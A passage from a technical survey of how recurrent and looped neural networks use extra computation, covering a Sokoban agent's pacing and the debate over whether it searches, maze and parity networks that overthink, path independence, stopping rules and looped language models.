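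In a further experiment, new networks could also choose a no-op, an action that does nothing. Moving still carried a penalty of 0.1, while the penalty for a no-op was set between 0.05 and 0.1. The smaller the no-op penalty, the more often the networks replaced walking in cycles with no-ops, and the total number of steps spent on the two stayed roughly constant. The networks still solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels, but a ten-point difference is large enough that changing the penalty may have affected more than pacing.

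The network may not make a separate decision to stop and compute, although Taufeeque and colleagues call its pacing deliberate. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31%, so the network doesn't clearly represent that it is pacing. Reinforcement learning could have produced the behaviour more simply, by favouring harmless moves whenever no route is strong enough to determine a push. Either way, pacing during training gave the network practice at computing while the boxes stayed still, much as they do in a thinking step.

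### Does the network search?

The computation resembles search in several ways. The network extends different path segments at once, drops those that run into obstacles and chooses between competing ones. Bush and colleagues compare it to a parallel bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. They also show the network switching boxes to different targets or abandoning a promising route for a longer one that works.

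In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues took the opposite view, though with low confidence. Their definition of search allows partial plans but requires the system to select the plan with the highest predicted value. They found no sign that the network held several plans at once, and no mechanism for comparing the plans' values. They also looked for separate values for different plans and found none. Probes could predict the network's overall estimate of its future reward almost perfectly, but this estimate may come from counting the squares on the planned route.

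The number of thinking steps the DRC network needed for a level didn't correlate with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly extends the partial solution with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. This is good evidence that the network doesn't imitate A* step by step, but weaker evidence against search in general. A* examines positions one after another, while DRC extends routes all over the board at once, so DRC's computing time should depend more on the length of a route than on the number of alternatives.

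In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues filled part of the gap by finding two routes active at the same time and a mechanism that chose between them. They now argue that the path channels act as a learned value function, in which positive values spread along a path from targets and negative values spread from obstacles. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that itself optimises for an objective.

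But one of their own experiments shows that this is far from comparing whole plans. They started the network with two partial routes already in its state, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one because it arrived with a higher activation. It chose the shorter one when the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two. In ordinary play, the network tends to find short routes because they connect sooner, not because it calculates that a long route takes more moves.

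The disagreement is therefore mostly about the definition of search. DRC does generate and reject partial routes, which counts as search if candidates can be fragments of a plan and can be evaluated locally. On the evidence so far, it doesn't assign a value to each complete plan and choose the plan with the highest value, so it doesn't meet the stricter definition from 2024. NicholasKees and janus warn that the familiar examples of search cover only a small part of the possible algorithms, and DRC is a good example of one that isn't covered.

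The extra iterations can build a plan while also extracting more complex features from the board, as a deeper network without recurrence would. When only the success rates were known, it was hard to rule out that the iterations only extracted features and did no planning. Later work makes that much less likely, because the features that develop during a wait are routes, and changing them changes where the agent goes. The comparison with a deeper network is still apt, since the ResNet also forms a plan layer by layer.

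### Whether training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues gave a reason to expect trained systems to learn to search. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a complex task may need a huge number of different responses. A procedure that searches for a good response can be described much more briefly than a list of every response.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the assumption that a simple program is a short one. A short program can take an enormous amount of time to run, as bogosort does when it sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. A neural network in training has fixed limits on layers, operations and memory, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to get the best results within them. Computation used to evaluate candidates can't be used to produce a better direct response. On this argument, training should produce collections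 of heuristics, or controllers that work like a thermostat, more often than inner search.

The post allows an exception for domains with few regularities, such as randomised mazes, where no shortcut can replace working out the answer. Sokoban is close to this exception because a program generated the training levels, and a small change to the walls can rule out a route that worked before. DRC's computing time is also less strictly limited than the post assumes. The network runs a fixed number of iterations per move, but it can carry unfinished work over to the next move and gain more time by walking in a circle. A search-like process in DRC would therefore not contradict the post's argument.

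One commenter objected that a network could fall between pure search and no search by learning heuristics that make its search efficient. The post's author accepted that there is a continuum, but said that the more a network relies on heuristics, the less its process resembles search. DRC is somewhere in the middle, because its kernels are heuristics that restrict it to likely routes, but the competition between those routes still affects the result.

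johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defended the expectation of learned search by defining it differently. A general search process takes any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Listing and scoring every option is only the crudest way to do this. Efficient methods use heuristics that apply to many problems, and they break a problem into smaller ones of the same kind. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, for instance, one can first look for a route to Sacramento and use the same method for the rest. Such a procedure could be worth its computing cost because a network can reuse it so widely.

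Critics in the discussion replied that this definition covers nearly every way of solving problems. johnswentworth answered that it excludes methods that work only on a few kinds of problem. By that standard, DRC's kernels are a weak example. They work on any arrangement of walls, boxes and targets, within size limits, but extending box routes is useful for little besides Sokoban.

Another disagreement was about which measure of simplicity training favours. One side argued that behaviours with short descriptions occupy more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to reach them. The other replied that gradient descent favours functions that are small in a mathematical sense, which need not have short descriptions. DRC can't settle this, because its designers built in a short, reusable rule before training by making the network apply the same kernels at every square and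 every iteration.

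## Maze and bit-string networks that collapse or settle when run for longer

DRC has to act while it plans, so its computing time is hard to separate from its play, but a maze-solving network can finish computing before it answers. It receives a picture of the whole maze, applies the same block of layers for a chosen number of iterations, and outputs another picture that marks the shortest route. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* trained such networks on 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9 squares and tested them on mazes of 13 × 13, counting a maze as solved only if every square of the output was correct. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 iterations and over 70% when run for 25.

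Running a network for more iterations after it had solved a maze could undo the solution. One network, trained with six iterations, showed two routes out of the start at iteration 4 and the correct route at iterations 7 and 8, but a few squares changed to wrong values at iteration 9. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, ran similar networks for much longer. In a clear case of overthinking, accuracy on 13 × 13 mazes peaked at about 86% around iteration 40 and then fell steeply.

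*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compared recurrent networks, which reuse one block of layers, with ordinary networks, whose layers all have separate weights. When trained and tested on mazes of the same size, the two types performed almost equally well at every depth from 8 to 44 layers, and both needed more depth for larger mazes. The recurrent network's advantage is that it can be made deeper after training.

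### Running parity

The second standard task is running parity, also called prefix sums modulo two. The network receives a string of bits and must output, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). For the string 1 0 1 1 0 1, the running count is 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, so the correct output is 1 1 0 1 1 0. Changing the first input bit would flip every output bit.

The obvious method goes from left to right and adds each new bit to the previous output, which takes one step per bit. A parallel method combines neighbouring bits in pairs and then combines the pairs, but it needs another round each time the string doubles in length. Convolutional networks have a stricter limit because, as in DRC, information moves only one position per layer. With five layers in the repeated block, the first bit of a 512-bit string can't affect the last output bit until about iteration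 100, compared with about iteration six for a 32-bit string.

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, recurrent networks trained on 32-bit strings solved over 90% of somewhat longer strings when given extra iterations. Ordinary networks with up to 528 layers solved at most 53% of 40-bit strings, even though the deepest could easily carry information from one end of the string to the other. The recurrent networks got the first output bits right early and the last ones only at the end, as they would if they worked from left to right.

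### Input injection and progressive training

Bansal and colleagues proposed two changes to stop the decline. The first, input injection, gives every iteration an undamaged copy of the problem. The earlier networks received the problem only as the starting state, so later iterations could not recover any part of the maze that the state had lost.

The second remedy was a new training procedure, meant to prevent behaviour that works only at one particular iteration. The researchers ran the network for a random number of iterations and treated the resulting state as a new starting point. They then ran it for a second random number of iterations and adjusted the weights to improve only the answer at the end of this second run. The two runs never totalled more than 30 iterations.

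Suppose n is 12 and k is 9. The network has to turn a half-finished state into a correct answer in nine iterations. On another example it might have to continue from a state that is already correct, in which case it must leave the answer alone. Since any state may be a starting point, the network can't rely on counting its iterations. This is progressive training. The researchers combined its loss, a measure of error, with the usual loss after 30 iterations:

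L = (1 − α) L(30 iterations) + α L(progressive)

The best weight α differed between tasks. It was 1 for bit strings, 0.5 for chess puzzles and only 0.01 for mazes.

They trained networks on 32-bit strings, 9 × 9 mazes and the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles in a public collection, then tested them on harder problems. The chess networks had to mark the piece to move and its destination. The table gives the highest average accuracy that each type of network reached at any iteration.

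| Design | 512-bit strings | 59 × 59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Progressive training only | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Input injection only | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Both remedies | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

Input injection made a larger difference than progressive training on both strings and mazes. Progressive training mainly made the string networks peak sooner, at iteration 237 instead of 466. On mazes, it also made success much more consistent between training runs.

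The chess results look nearly equal in the table because it shows only peak accuracy. Either remedy alone was enough for a recurrent network to find most of the moves. After about 70 iterations, however, accuracy fell seriously in every type except the one with both remedies, which kept its accuracy. Even with both, accuracy on much harder puzzles appeared to level off, so the extra iterations did not make a network that could solve easy puzzles good at hard ones.

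The networks with both remedies also solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201 × 201 squares. Another 20 outputs had a single wrong pixel, and none had more than seven. The researchers also ran 20,000 iterations on an 801 × 801 maze. A caption gives 10,000, but the paper's count of 100,004 layers fits 20,000.

The results depend on the details of training. When the researchers always set n to 0, so that the network was trained with different running times but never to continue from a half-finished state, accuracy on 512-bit strings fell from 97% to 90%. In preliminary tests, they also weighted errors at later iterations more heavily in the loss. These networks solved 94% of 33 × 33 mazes but none of the 59 × 59 mazes, so good extrapolation to one size does not guarantee good extrapolation to a larger one.

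The averages leave out networks that failed to reach 99% accuracy on their training problems. This removed about half of the chess networks and one in five of the maze networks with input injection. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* likewise found that many trained networks with input injection extrapolate poorly. The two remedies allow training to find a procedure that keeps working when run for longer, but they don't ensure it.

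Overthinking also occurs on easier problems. On 24-bit strings, which are shorter than those in training, the networks without input injection reached the correct answers but lost them when run for longer.

### Swapping and erasing the state

Bansal and colleagues also changed the state of trained networks while they solved 13 × 13 mazes. With both remedies, a network normally needed about 22 iterations. Setting the state to zero after the first iteration barely changed this number, and adding random noise raised it to 25. They then ran a network for 50 iterations, long enough to solve the maze, and replaced its state with one from a different maze. The network replaced the other maze's route with the correct one in about 29 iterations, with 100% accuracy. Without input injection, networks solved no mazes after any of these changes.

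In the swap test, the networks without input injection were bound to fail, because their state was their only record of the maze. The networks with input injection recovered, which shows that their state holds a draft of the solution that the update repeatedly corrects to fit the maze. A wrong draft slowed them down more than an empty one, presumably because they had to remove the wrong route as well as build the right one.

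The same process also corrects the answer when the problem changes. After a network had solved a 48-bit string, the researchers flipped one input bit, which reversed the correct output from that position onwards. The network recovered, and did so sooner when the flipped bit was nearer the end of the string. This fits a correction that travels along the string at a steady speed.

*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) re-tested the released maze network on 32 mazes of each size. The network solved every 9 × 9 maze at every iteration from 25 to 120. The experimenters then froze the state at each pixel as soon as that pixel's answer had changed for the last time, which happened at iteration 6 on average. With these pixels frozen, the network solved none of the mazes. Other pixels apparently depend on a pixel's state continuing to update after its own answer is final.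 The readout complicates this slightly because it also uses neighbouring pixels, so freezing the state at one pixel doesn't completely fix its answer. The test also covers only one trained network.

### Measuring path independence

Anil and colleagues turned the idea behind the swap test into a measurement. They expected path-independent networks, which reach the same long-run behaviour from any starting state, to make better use of extra iterations. To test this, they ran a network on problem A from its usual starting state, a list of zeros, until it reached a final state a. They did the same for problem B, then ran problem A again starting from B's final state, which gave a second final state a′. The asymptotic alignment score is the cosine similarity of the two final states for A:

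score = (a · a′) / (‖a‖ ‖a′‖)

The score is 1 if the two states point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. The researchers averaged the score over many problems.

A network can score well on ordinary swaps and still reach a wrong answer from some other starting state, so a further test searched for the worst starting states. One maze network had an alignment score of 1.00 and solved every 13 × 13 maze, and both figures stayed the same when it began from the worst states the search found. Another network, with a score of 0.32, solved 87% of the mazes from its usual starting state but none from the worst ones.

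Path independence requires both input injection and shared weights. A network without input injection would lose the information about the problem, and one without shared weights would run out of layers, leaving no long-run behaviour to measure. Even with both features, many networks still depend on their starting state.

Across networks that differed in depth, learning rate and training method, higher alignment scores went with higher accuracy after many iterations. This correlation could have had another cause, so Anil and colleagues retrained 12 running-parity networks with changes meant to raise or lower path independence. One version started half of the examples from random noise, and another varied the number of iterations. Both changes raised the alignment score and improved accuracy on strings of the training length and on longer ones. Penalising networks for reaching similar final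 states from different starts lowered both the score and accuracy.

These results make a causal link more likely, although random starts and a penalty may also affect training in other ways. The most direct demonstration came from networks trained with random starts at a depth of only five layers. At that depth they were still far from settling and answered poorly, but they reached perfect accuracy when run for many more iterations. Their weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from computing time alone.

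Random starting states also helped in a newer family of networks. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) added them to the training of a small recurrent model, which raised its accuracy from 44.9% to 68.6% on mazes and from 84.8% to 86.0% on Sudoku without extra iterations. The paper also ran a network from several starting states and favoured the runs that had settled best. This is a simple form of search over runs that uses the degree of settling to evaluate them.

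### Equilibrium models and contractions

Some designers make the fixed point part of the network's definition. An equilibrium model outputs the answer it reads from a state z* that satisfies

z* = f(z*, x)

The model can find z* by applying f repeatedly, as a recurrent network does. It can also use a numerical equation solver, which uses how far f moves the state to compute a better guess. More computing time then gives a more exact solution to the equation. *Solve the Loop* (2026) found that an equilibrium-style language model can learn to start close to its fixed point, so later iterations change the state little.

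Nothing in the equation ensures that a fixed point exists, that there is only one, or that repeated updates reach it. A contraction does ensure this. An update is a contraction if there is some number K below 1 such that, for any two states u and v,

‖f(u, x) − f(v, x)‖ ≤ K ‖u − v‖

Each iteration then reduces the distance between any two states to at most K times its previous value, so after t iterations the distance is at most Kᵗ times the original. All starting states therefore approach the same fixed point, and noise in the state dies away. The averaging recurrence is a contraction with K = 1/2.

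*Rethinking Deep Thinking* used this property to repair networks with input injection, restricting their weights so that the update was approximately a contraction. It used a K only slightly below 1 so that the network would not settle quickly. With a much smaller K, the network could settle before distant parts of a maze noticeably affected each other. For example, if a wall in one corner takes 200 iterations to affect the opposite corner, its influence there can be as small as K to the power 200. That is about 13% of the original when K is 0.99, but less than a billionth when K is 0.9.

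A useful network needn't shrink small changes to its state in every direction. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied two Tiny Recursive Models, small networks that repeatedly update a pair of internal states, on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles. At every state examined, some small change would have grown in the next step, and in solved puzzles the fastest-growing change typically grew about 27-fold. But in the direction the network was moving, differences usually shrank to about a third of their size or less. In one of the two models, even the fastest-growing changes died away within 16 steps.

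The two models normally had a limit of 16 steps. When Krishna and colleagues let them run for 512, the share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% in one and from 74.4% to 91.9% in the other. These figures count a puzzle as solved once the correct answer has appeared, so they could hide overthinking, in which a model later loses that answer. The first model lost the answer to only 16 of the 875 puzzles it solved, and it had recovered all 16 by the end.

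### Settling on a wrong answer

When a network settles, its answer stops changing, but that answer may be wrong. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition under which the answer can no longer change. The readout gives the same answer for all states within a certain distance of the current one, called the margin. If the lengths of all the remaining steps add up to less than the margin, the state can never move far enough to change the answer. For example, steps of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on, halving each time, add up to 0.8, so the answer is final if the margin is 1.

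Shrinking steps do not guarantee that a network's state will settle. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so a state that keeps moving in one direction by these amounts will eventually pass any margin. This may explain a result in *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) for a gated recurrent network trained to recognise objects in pictures. The network's steps shrank almost to zero after about 20 iterations, yet its errors kept increasing and its accuracy on corrupted pictures fell.

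Viakhirev and colleagues removed parts of a Sudoku network to test how settling differs from being right. The full network combined information along rows, columns and boxes, the groups to which Sudoku's rules apply. Without this structure, the network settled more strongly than any other version but solved nothing. When they instead removed an extra injection of the puzzle before each update, the update simply copied the state, which also made the network perfectly stable but useless.

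A third change added a training penalty on the size of the network's last update, alongside the usual penalty for wrong answers. Together, the two penalties encourage the network to make the correct answer a fixed point. The network trained with 16 recurrent steps on puzzles with up to half the squares blank. On harder puzzles, it solved 19% in 16 steps and 34% with more. Without the update penalty, its state drifted and it solved only 3%.

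In these tests every puzzle had the same number of squares, so a harder puzzle mainly required more steps. A larger maze requires more steps but is also a larger picture, and either change may make a network fail. In the tests by Viakhirev and colleagues, networks that had learned a task on small graphs completely failed on larger ones, although some could handle longer chains of reasoning on graphs of the original size. In a severe case of overthinking on their addition task, one type of network that neither settled nor clearly drifted solved 95% of problems after 32 steps but only 5% after 128.

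Networks can also settle on wrong answers. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) examined Hierarchical Reasoning Models, which are related to the Tiny Recursive Models, and found several fixed points for the same puzzle, some of which corresponded to wrong answers. The network stayed at the first fixed point it reached. If that one is wrong, more iterations can't help, but a different starting state might.

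Krishna and colleagues found that their networks' state settled soon after a correct answer and never settled on puzzles the networks never solved. The difference from the Hierarchical Reasoning Models could come from the architecture, the training or the puzzles. Since settling can be good evidence of a correct answer in one network and poor evidence in another, its reliability has to be checked for each network.

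### Dead-end filling

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, asked what procedure the maze networks had learned. They took the best network from each of the two earlier projects: DT-Net, Bansal and colleagues' network with both remedies, and PI-Net, an equilibrium model that Anil and colleagues trained for path independence. Both extrapolated well on ordinary mazes. Given 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all the test mazes up to 99 × 99, while PI-Net became less accurate beyond 59 × 59.

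DT-Net's answers closely match those of dead-end filling, a method that solves a maze in rounds. Each round fills in every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the end. If a corridor of three squares branches off the correct route and leads nowhere, the first round fills the far square, which makes the middle square a dead end. The second round fills the middle square, and the third fills the last. When no dead ends remain, the open squares form the route, and further rounds change nothing.

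Dead-end filling suits a convolutional network because each square needs information only from its neighbours. It also explains why larger mazes take more iterations, since they contain longer dead ends. DT-Net's output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes of various kinds, including many that dead-end filling solves incorrectly.

Those wrong answers come from mazes with loops. Every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling never removes the loop. None of DT-Net's training mazes had loops, so training never penalised this weakness. When Knutson and colleagues opened extra passages in the test mazes, accuracy fell rapidly, and DT-Net left whole loops in its answers. Its outputs did not change after 30 iterations because the procedure had finished, so running it for longer could not help.

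But DT-Net has not learned exactly this method. In its training mazes, the start was always at a dead end. Dead-end filling would still find the route if the start were moved to a square with several open neighbours, but this change cut DT-Net's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. The swap experiments suggest another difference, because plain dead-end filling never reopens a filled square and so couldn't recover from another maze's state. A network that does recover must have some way to reopen squares.

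Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9 × 9 mazes with varying numbers of loops, and even a very small number greatly improved overall accuracy. But as they added more loops, the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and their outputs no longer matched a recognisable method. Loop-free mazes may be easy to extrapolate on because a simple local rule solves them. With loops, finding the shortest route requires comparing the lengths of several routes, which may be harder to learn in a form that works at every size.

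### Answers that stay the same while the state cycles

Knutson and colleagues also followed the networks' states from iteration 3,001 to 3,400, using 100 mazes of each size. PI-Net always reached a fixed point, but DT-Net did so on only 15 of the 9 × 9 mazes and on none of the larger ones. Its state usually alternated between two points, and sometimes between two loops. The changes in the state shrink at first, but on most mazes they level off above zero. This conflicts with the conclusion of Bansal and colleagues, who had seen the changes shrink and inferred that their networks converge to fixed points.

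Although DT-Net's state kept cycling, it solved every ordinary maze in the test, including those of sizes at which PI-Net settled perfectly but made mistakes. Cycling doesn't affect the answer if the readout uses only the part of the state that stays fixed. For example, if the state alternates between (7, 1) and (7, −1) and the readout uses only the first number, the answer never changes.

Path independence allows for this, since it requires the same long-run behaviour from every starting state but doesn't require a fixed point. Anil and colleagues had already found a highly path-independent maze network whose state ended in a cycle, and in a different cycle when they used another solver, with accuracy above 99.9% both times. The answer stays correct as long as the state stays in a region that the readout maps to the correct solution.

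### Choosing when to stop

A network that overthinks must stop near its peak accuracy without access to the correct answers, whereas one that keeps its answers can run to a generous fixed limit. In Graves's adaptive computation time, the network outputs a small halting score at each iteration and stops once the scores add up to nearly 1. Training penalises every iteration, which encourages the network to finish early.

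Tran and colleagues argue that this penalty can make networks stop too soon to benefit from extra iterations. They took networks trained on nearly clean pictures and tested them on pictures with noise, blur and other corruptions. One network using adaptive computation time stopped after about two iterations and averaged 50.4% accuracy on the most heavily corrupted pictures.

Their alternative adds a second task that needs no labels. They rotate each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the angle as well as the object. Because they know the angle at test time, they can measure accuracy on this task at each of 100 iterations. They then use the object predictions from the iteration with the highest angle accuracy. This raised the same network's average to 52.5%, close to the 52.9% it would have scored with the best choice of iteration.

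The method chooses one iteration for a whole set of pictures and must run all 100 before choosing, so it prevents overthinking but saves little time. It also depends on the two tasks becoming easier and harder together. For one noisy picture of a cat, the network's confidence in the correct animal rose while its predicted angle was wrong. Tran and colleagues did not test mazes or bit strings, where turning the problem would provide a less natural second task.

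Another possible rule is to stop when the network's state stops changing. On Krishna and colleagues' Sudoku puzzles, this rule would have distinguished solved puzzles from unsolved ones quite well. At step 16, one part of the first model's state was changing by about 2.5% per step on puzzles it had already solved, and by about 76% on those it would solve later. But as Knutson and colleagues point out, the rule would never stop a network whose state alternates between two points.

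Watching the answer instead of the state would solve that problem, but an answer can stay the same for many iterations and then change. Viakhirev and colleagues give the example of an update that subtracts a fixed amount from a number at each step, with an answer that depends only on whether the number is positive. If the number starts at 100 and falls by 1 each time, the answer stays the same for almost 100 iterations before it changes.

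## Language models and other transformers that repeat their layers

The transformers behind most language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually predict the next token. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens, and a second operation then processes each token's list separately.

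A looped transformer sends the lists of numbers that represent the tokens through the same block of layers several times instead of once, and each pass is a loop. A block of 24 layers that runs four times does about as much computation as a 96-layer transformer, with a quarter of the layer weights. The extra computation happens before the model chooses the next token, so looping adds computing time without the additional tokens that a model produces when it reasons in writing.

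The added depth still takes time and memory. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that sharing weights reduces the number of weights but not the amount of sequential computation. Transformers also store intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), standard implementations store a separate set of these results for every loop, so four loops need four times as much of this memory as one.

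### Following links through a graph

In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically when a looped block benefits from running past its training depth. They used a simplified transformer that learns graph connectivity. Given a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with links between some of them, the model has to decide whether a chain of links joins each pair of vertices.

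The model receives the graph as a grid of numbers, P, with one row and one column per vertex. Each row gives the chances of where a random walker starting at that vertex will be after one step. The walker stays put with a chance of at least one half and otherwise moves to a linked vertex. In a line of three vertices, a walker at the first vertex stays with chance 0.75 and moves to the middle with chance 0.25, so the entry for the first and third vertices is 0. Multiplying P by itself gives the chances after two steps, and that entry becomes 0.0625, then 0.125 after three steps. An entry is positive only if a chain of links joins its two vertices.

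Each loop triples the length of the chains the model can combine. Attention compares every row of the state with every other row, then uses the results to mix the rows, which multiplies three copies of the state together. Apart from a bias that training adds, the first loop turns the starting state P into P³, the second gives P⁹ and the third P²⁷. The model can therefore combine chains of up to 27 links after three loops and up to 729 after six.

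With the bias included, the state after t loops is

H(t) = E + g^((3^t − 1)/2) (P^(3^t) − E)

H(t) is a grid of the same size as P, and P^(3^t) holds the walker's chances after 3^t steps. E is a grid with 1/N in every position, where N is the number of vertices, so it contains no information about the links. The number g comes from training and controls how much of the graph's own pattern survives. To answer, the model computes a score for each pair of vertices i and j,

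score = H(i, j) / √(H(i, i) × H(j, j))

and reports a connection if the score exceeds a threshold, which was one half in the experiments.

### A bias that grows with each loop

If g were exactly 1, the two copies of E would cancel and extra loops would only spread the walker more evenly over the vertices it can reach. Training makes g slightly smaller than 1 because the walker hasn't spread out completely by the last training loop. The grid then differs a little from the target, and scaling it down slightly reduces the average squared error. If q is the scale after K training loops, the loss is

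½ [κ(1 − q)² + δq²]

Here κ is the average number of separate groups of vertices, minus one, and δ is the squared error that remains after K loops. The first term penalises blurring the groups together, and the second penalises the remaining error. The loss is lowest at q = κ/(κ + δ), which is below 1 whenever δ is above zero.

This compromise is harmless at the training depth, but its effect compounds in later loops. Each loop cubes the scale and multiplies the result by g, so the exponent on g is 13 after three loops, 364 after six and 1,093 after seven.

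Suppose κ is 7 and δ is 0.07, so that training scales the signal by 1/1.01 at three loops. The table shows what would happen later on a graph with two separate groups of equal size, once the walker has spread evenly through each group.

| Loops | Steps of the walker | Scale of the signal | Score for two unconnected vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 729 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
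| 8 | 6,561 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

A loss of 1% at three loops would leave only 8% of the signal at eight loops. The score for unconnected vertices would then exceed one half, and the model would wrongly classify them as connected.

Yang and colleagues trained a block with three loops on graphs made of eight separate 4-vertex paths, then tested it on two separate 16-vertex paths. With six loops, it labelled every pair of vertices correctly. With too few loops, it missed connections within a path, and with too many, it labelled vertices in different paths as connected. Three loops can cover 27 links and a 16-vertex path has only 15, but a random walker keeps doubling back and needs far more than 15 steps to spread along the path.

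Yang and colleagues write that using fewer or more than six loops fails in this example. Their formulas, however, guarantee correct labels at every depth from 6 to 10 if training has fully converged. By the same formulas, the bias at three loops is only about 0.02%, much less than in the hypothetical case, so it should take longer to do damage. More than one depth is therefore probably useful.

When this block runs for too long, its state settles on E, in which every pair of vertices looks connected, whatever the graph. One likely reason is that the block has no input injection, so later loops can't restore the fading signal.

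### Training depth and the size of the window

Training with more loops leaves less error for the bias to compensate for, which widens the window. Yang and colleagues trained blocks on 34-vertex paths and tested them on longer ones. A block trained with five loops solved paths of up to 56 vertices. With six loops the limit rose to 245, and with seven it was at least 4,096, the longest length tested.

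Harder training problems had the opposite effect when the number of loops stayed the same. A block trained with five loops on 13-vertex paths solved paths of up to 1,000 vertices, but one trained on 93-vertex paths solved paths of only up to 32 vertices, fewer than in its training graphs. Five loops left a large error on the 93-vertex paths, so training introduced a strong bias. In all these tests, the researchers used the test results to choose the best number of loops, so a user who has to choose in advance may do worse.

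On random graphs with 128 vertices, accuracy again rose as loops carried information through each group, then fell as false connections appeared. Training with four loops gave a wider range of useful loop counts than training with two.

Training with many loops can be difficult, though. When g started at about 0.96, blocks with up to four loops reached the best possible loss, while those with six or eight barely improved for the same amount of computation. This is because the formula gives 0.96 to the power 364 at six loops, which is less than a millionth and leaves almost no signal to learn from. Starting with g much closer to 1 solved this problem, but a block that started this way could already handle quite hard graphs before any training.

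The mathematical analysis covers a much simpler system than a language model. It assumes attention without its usual normalisation, a symmetric starting point, and training on the whole distribution of graphs instead of a finite sample. Yang and colleagues leave open whether other tasks behave the same way. Their result shows that a block can learn a useful step but be able to repeat it only a limited number of times.

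### Two language models at greater depth

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model as a proof of concept and found that running it for longer greatly improved its performance on reasoning tasks. *LoopCoder-v2* reports that the model has 3.5 billion weights and was trained on 800 billion tokens. The gains continued up to about 50 loops, where the model does as much computation as an ordinary one with 50 billion weights. Geiping and colleagues also observed path independence, and found that the model's state settled at different speeds on different text. Further loops change little once the state has settled, so the gains should level off earlier on text where it settles faster.

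The Ouro models, described by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, behaved differently. The researchers trained two models on up to 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller has 1.4 billion weights in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Both normally run through their layers four times. The researchers also trained the models further on worked solutions to make "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

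The table shows percentage accuracy at different numbers of loops. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and OlympiadBench has olympiad-level problems in mathematics and science.

| Model and test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B base, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| 2.6B base, MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
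| 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |

Most of the gain came from the second loop, and the fourth added little. Beyond four loops, the base models declined slowly, losing two or three points on MMLU by eight loops, while the larger Thinking model lost almost half its OlympiadBench score. This may be partly because a multiple-choice question needs a single judgement, whereas a written solution needs thousands of tokens, and an early mistake can make the rest wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Thinking model also writes long solutions and lost only about five points.

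Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro's answers to harmful requests kept becoming safer as the number of loops rose past four, while its scores on academic questions fell.

### How the two models learned to loop

The two teams chose the number of training loops in different ways. Geiping and colleagues drew it at random, from a distribution that Zhu and colleagues describe as mildly favouring shorter runs. Because the number of loops varies during training, the block has to produce a state that is useful at many depths.

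Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro with a maximum of eight loops for the first three trillion tokens, then reduced it to four because training became unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss. Although the smaller model had trained with up to eight loops early on, by the end it did worse at eight than at four. The later training never went past four loops, so it did not reward good performance at eight.

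A fixed maximum did not mean that Ouro learned to answer only at loop four. Training scored its predictions after every loop. A small component called an exit gate assigned a probability p(t) to stopping after loop t, and the loss was

p(1)ℓ(1) + p(2)ℓ(2) + p(3)ℓ(3) + p(4)ℓ(4) − β × entropy(p)

where ℓ(t) is the prediction error after loop t, and entropy measures how evenly the gate spreads its probabilities. Without the entropy term, the gate tends to favour the last loop. That loop then gets most of the training and becomes better still, until the gate hardly uses the others. The number β sets how strongly training resists this.

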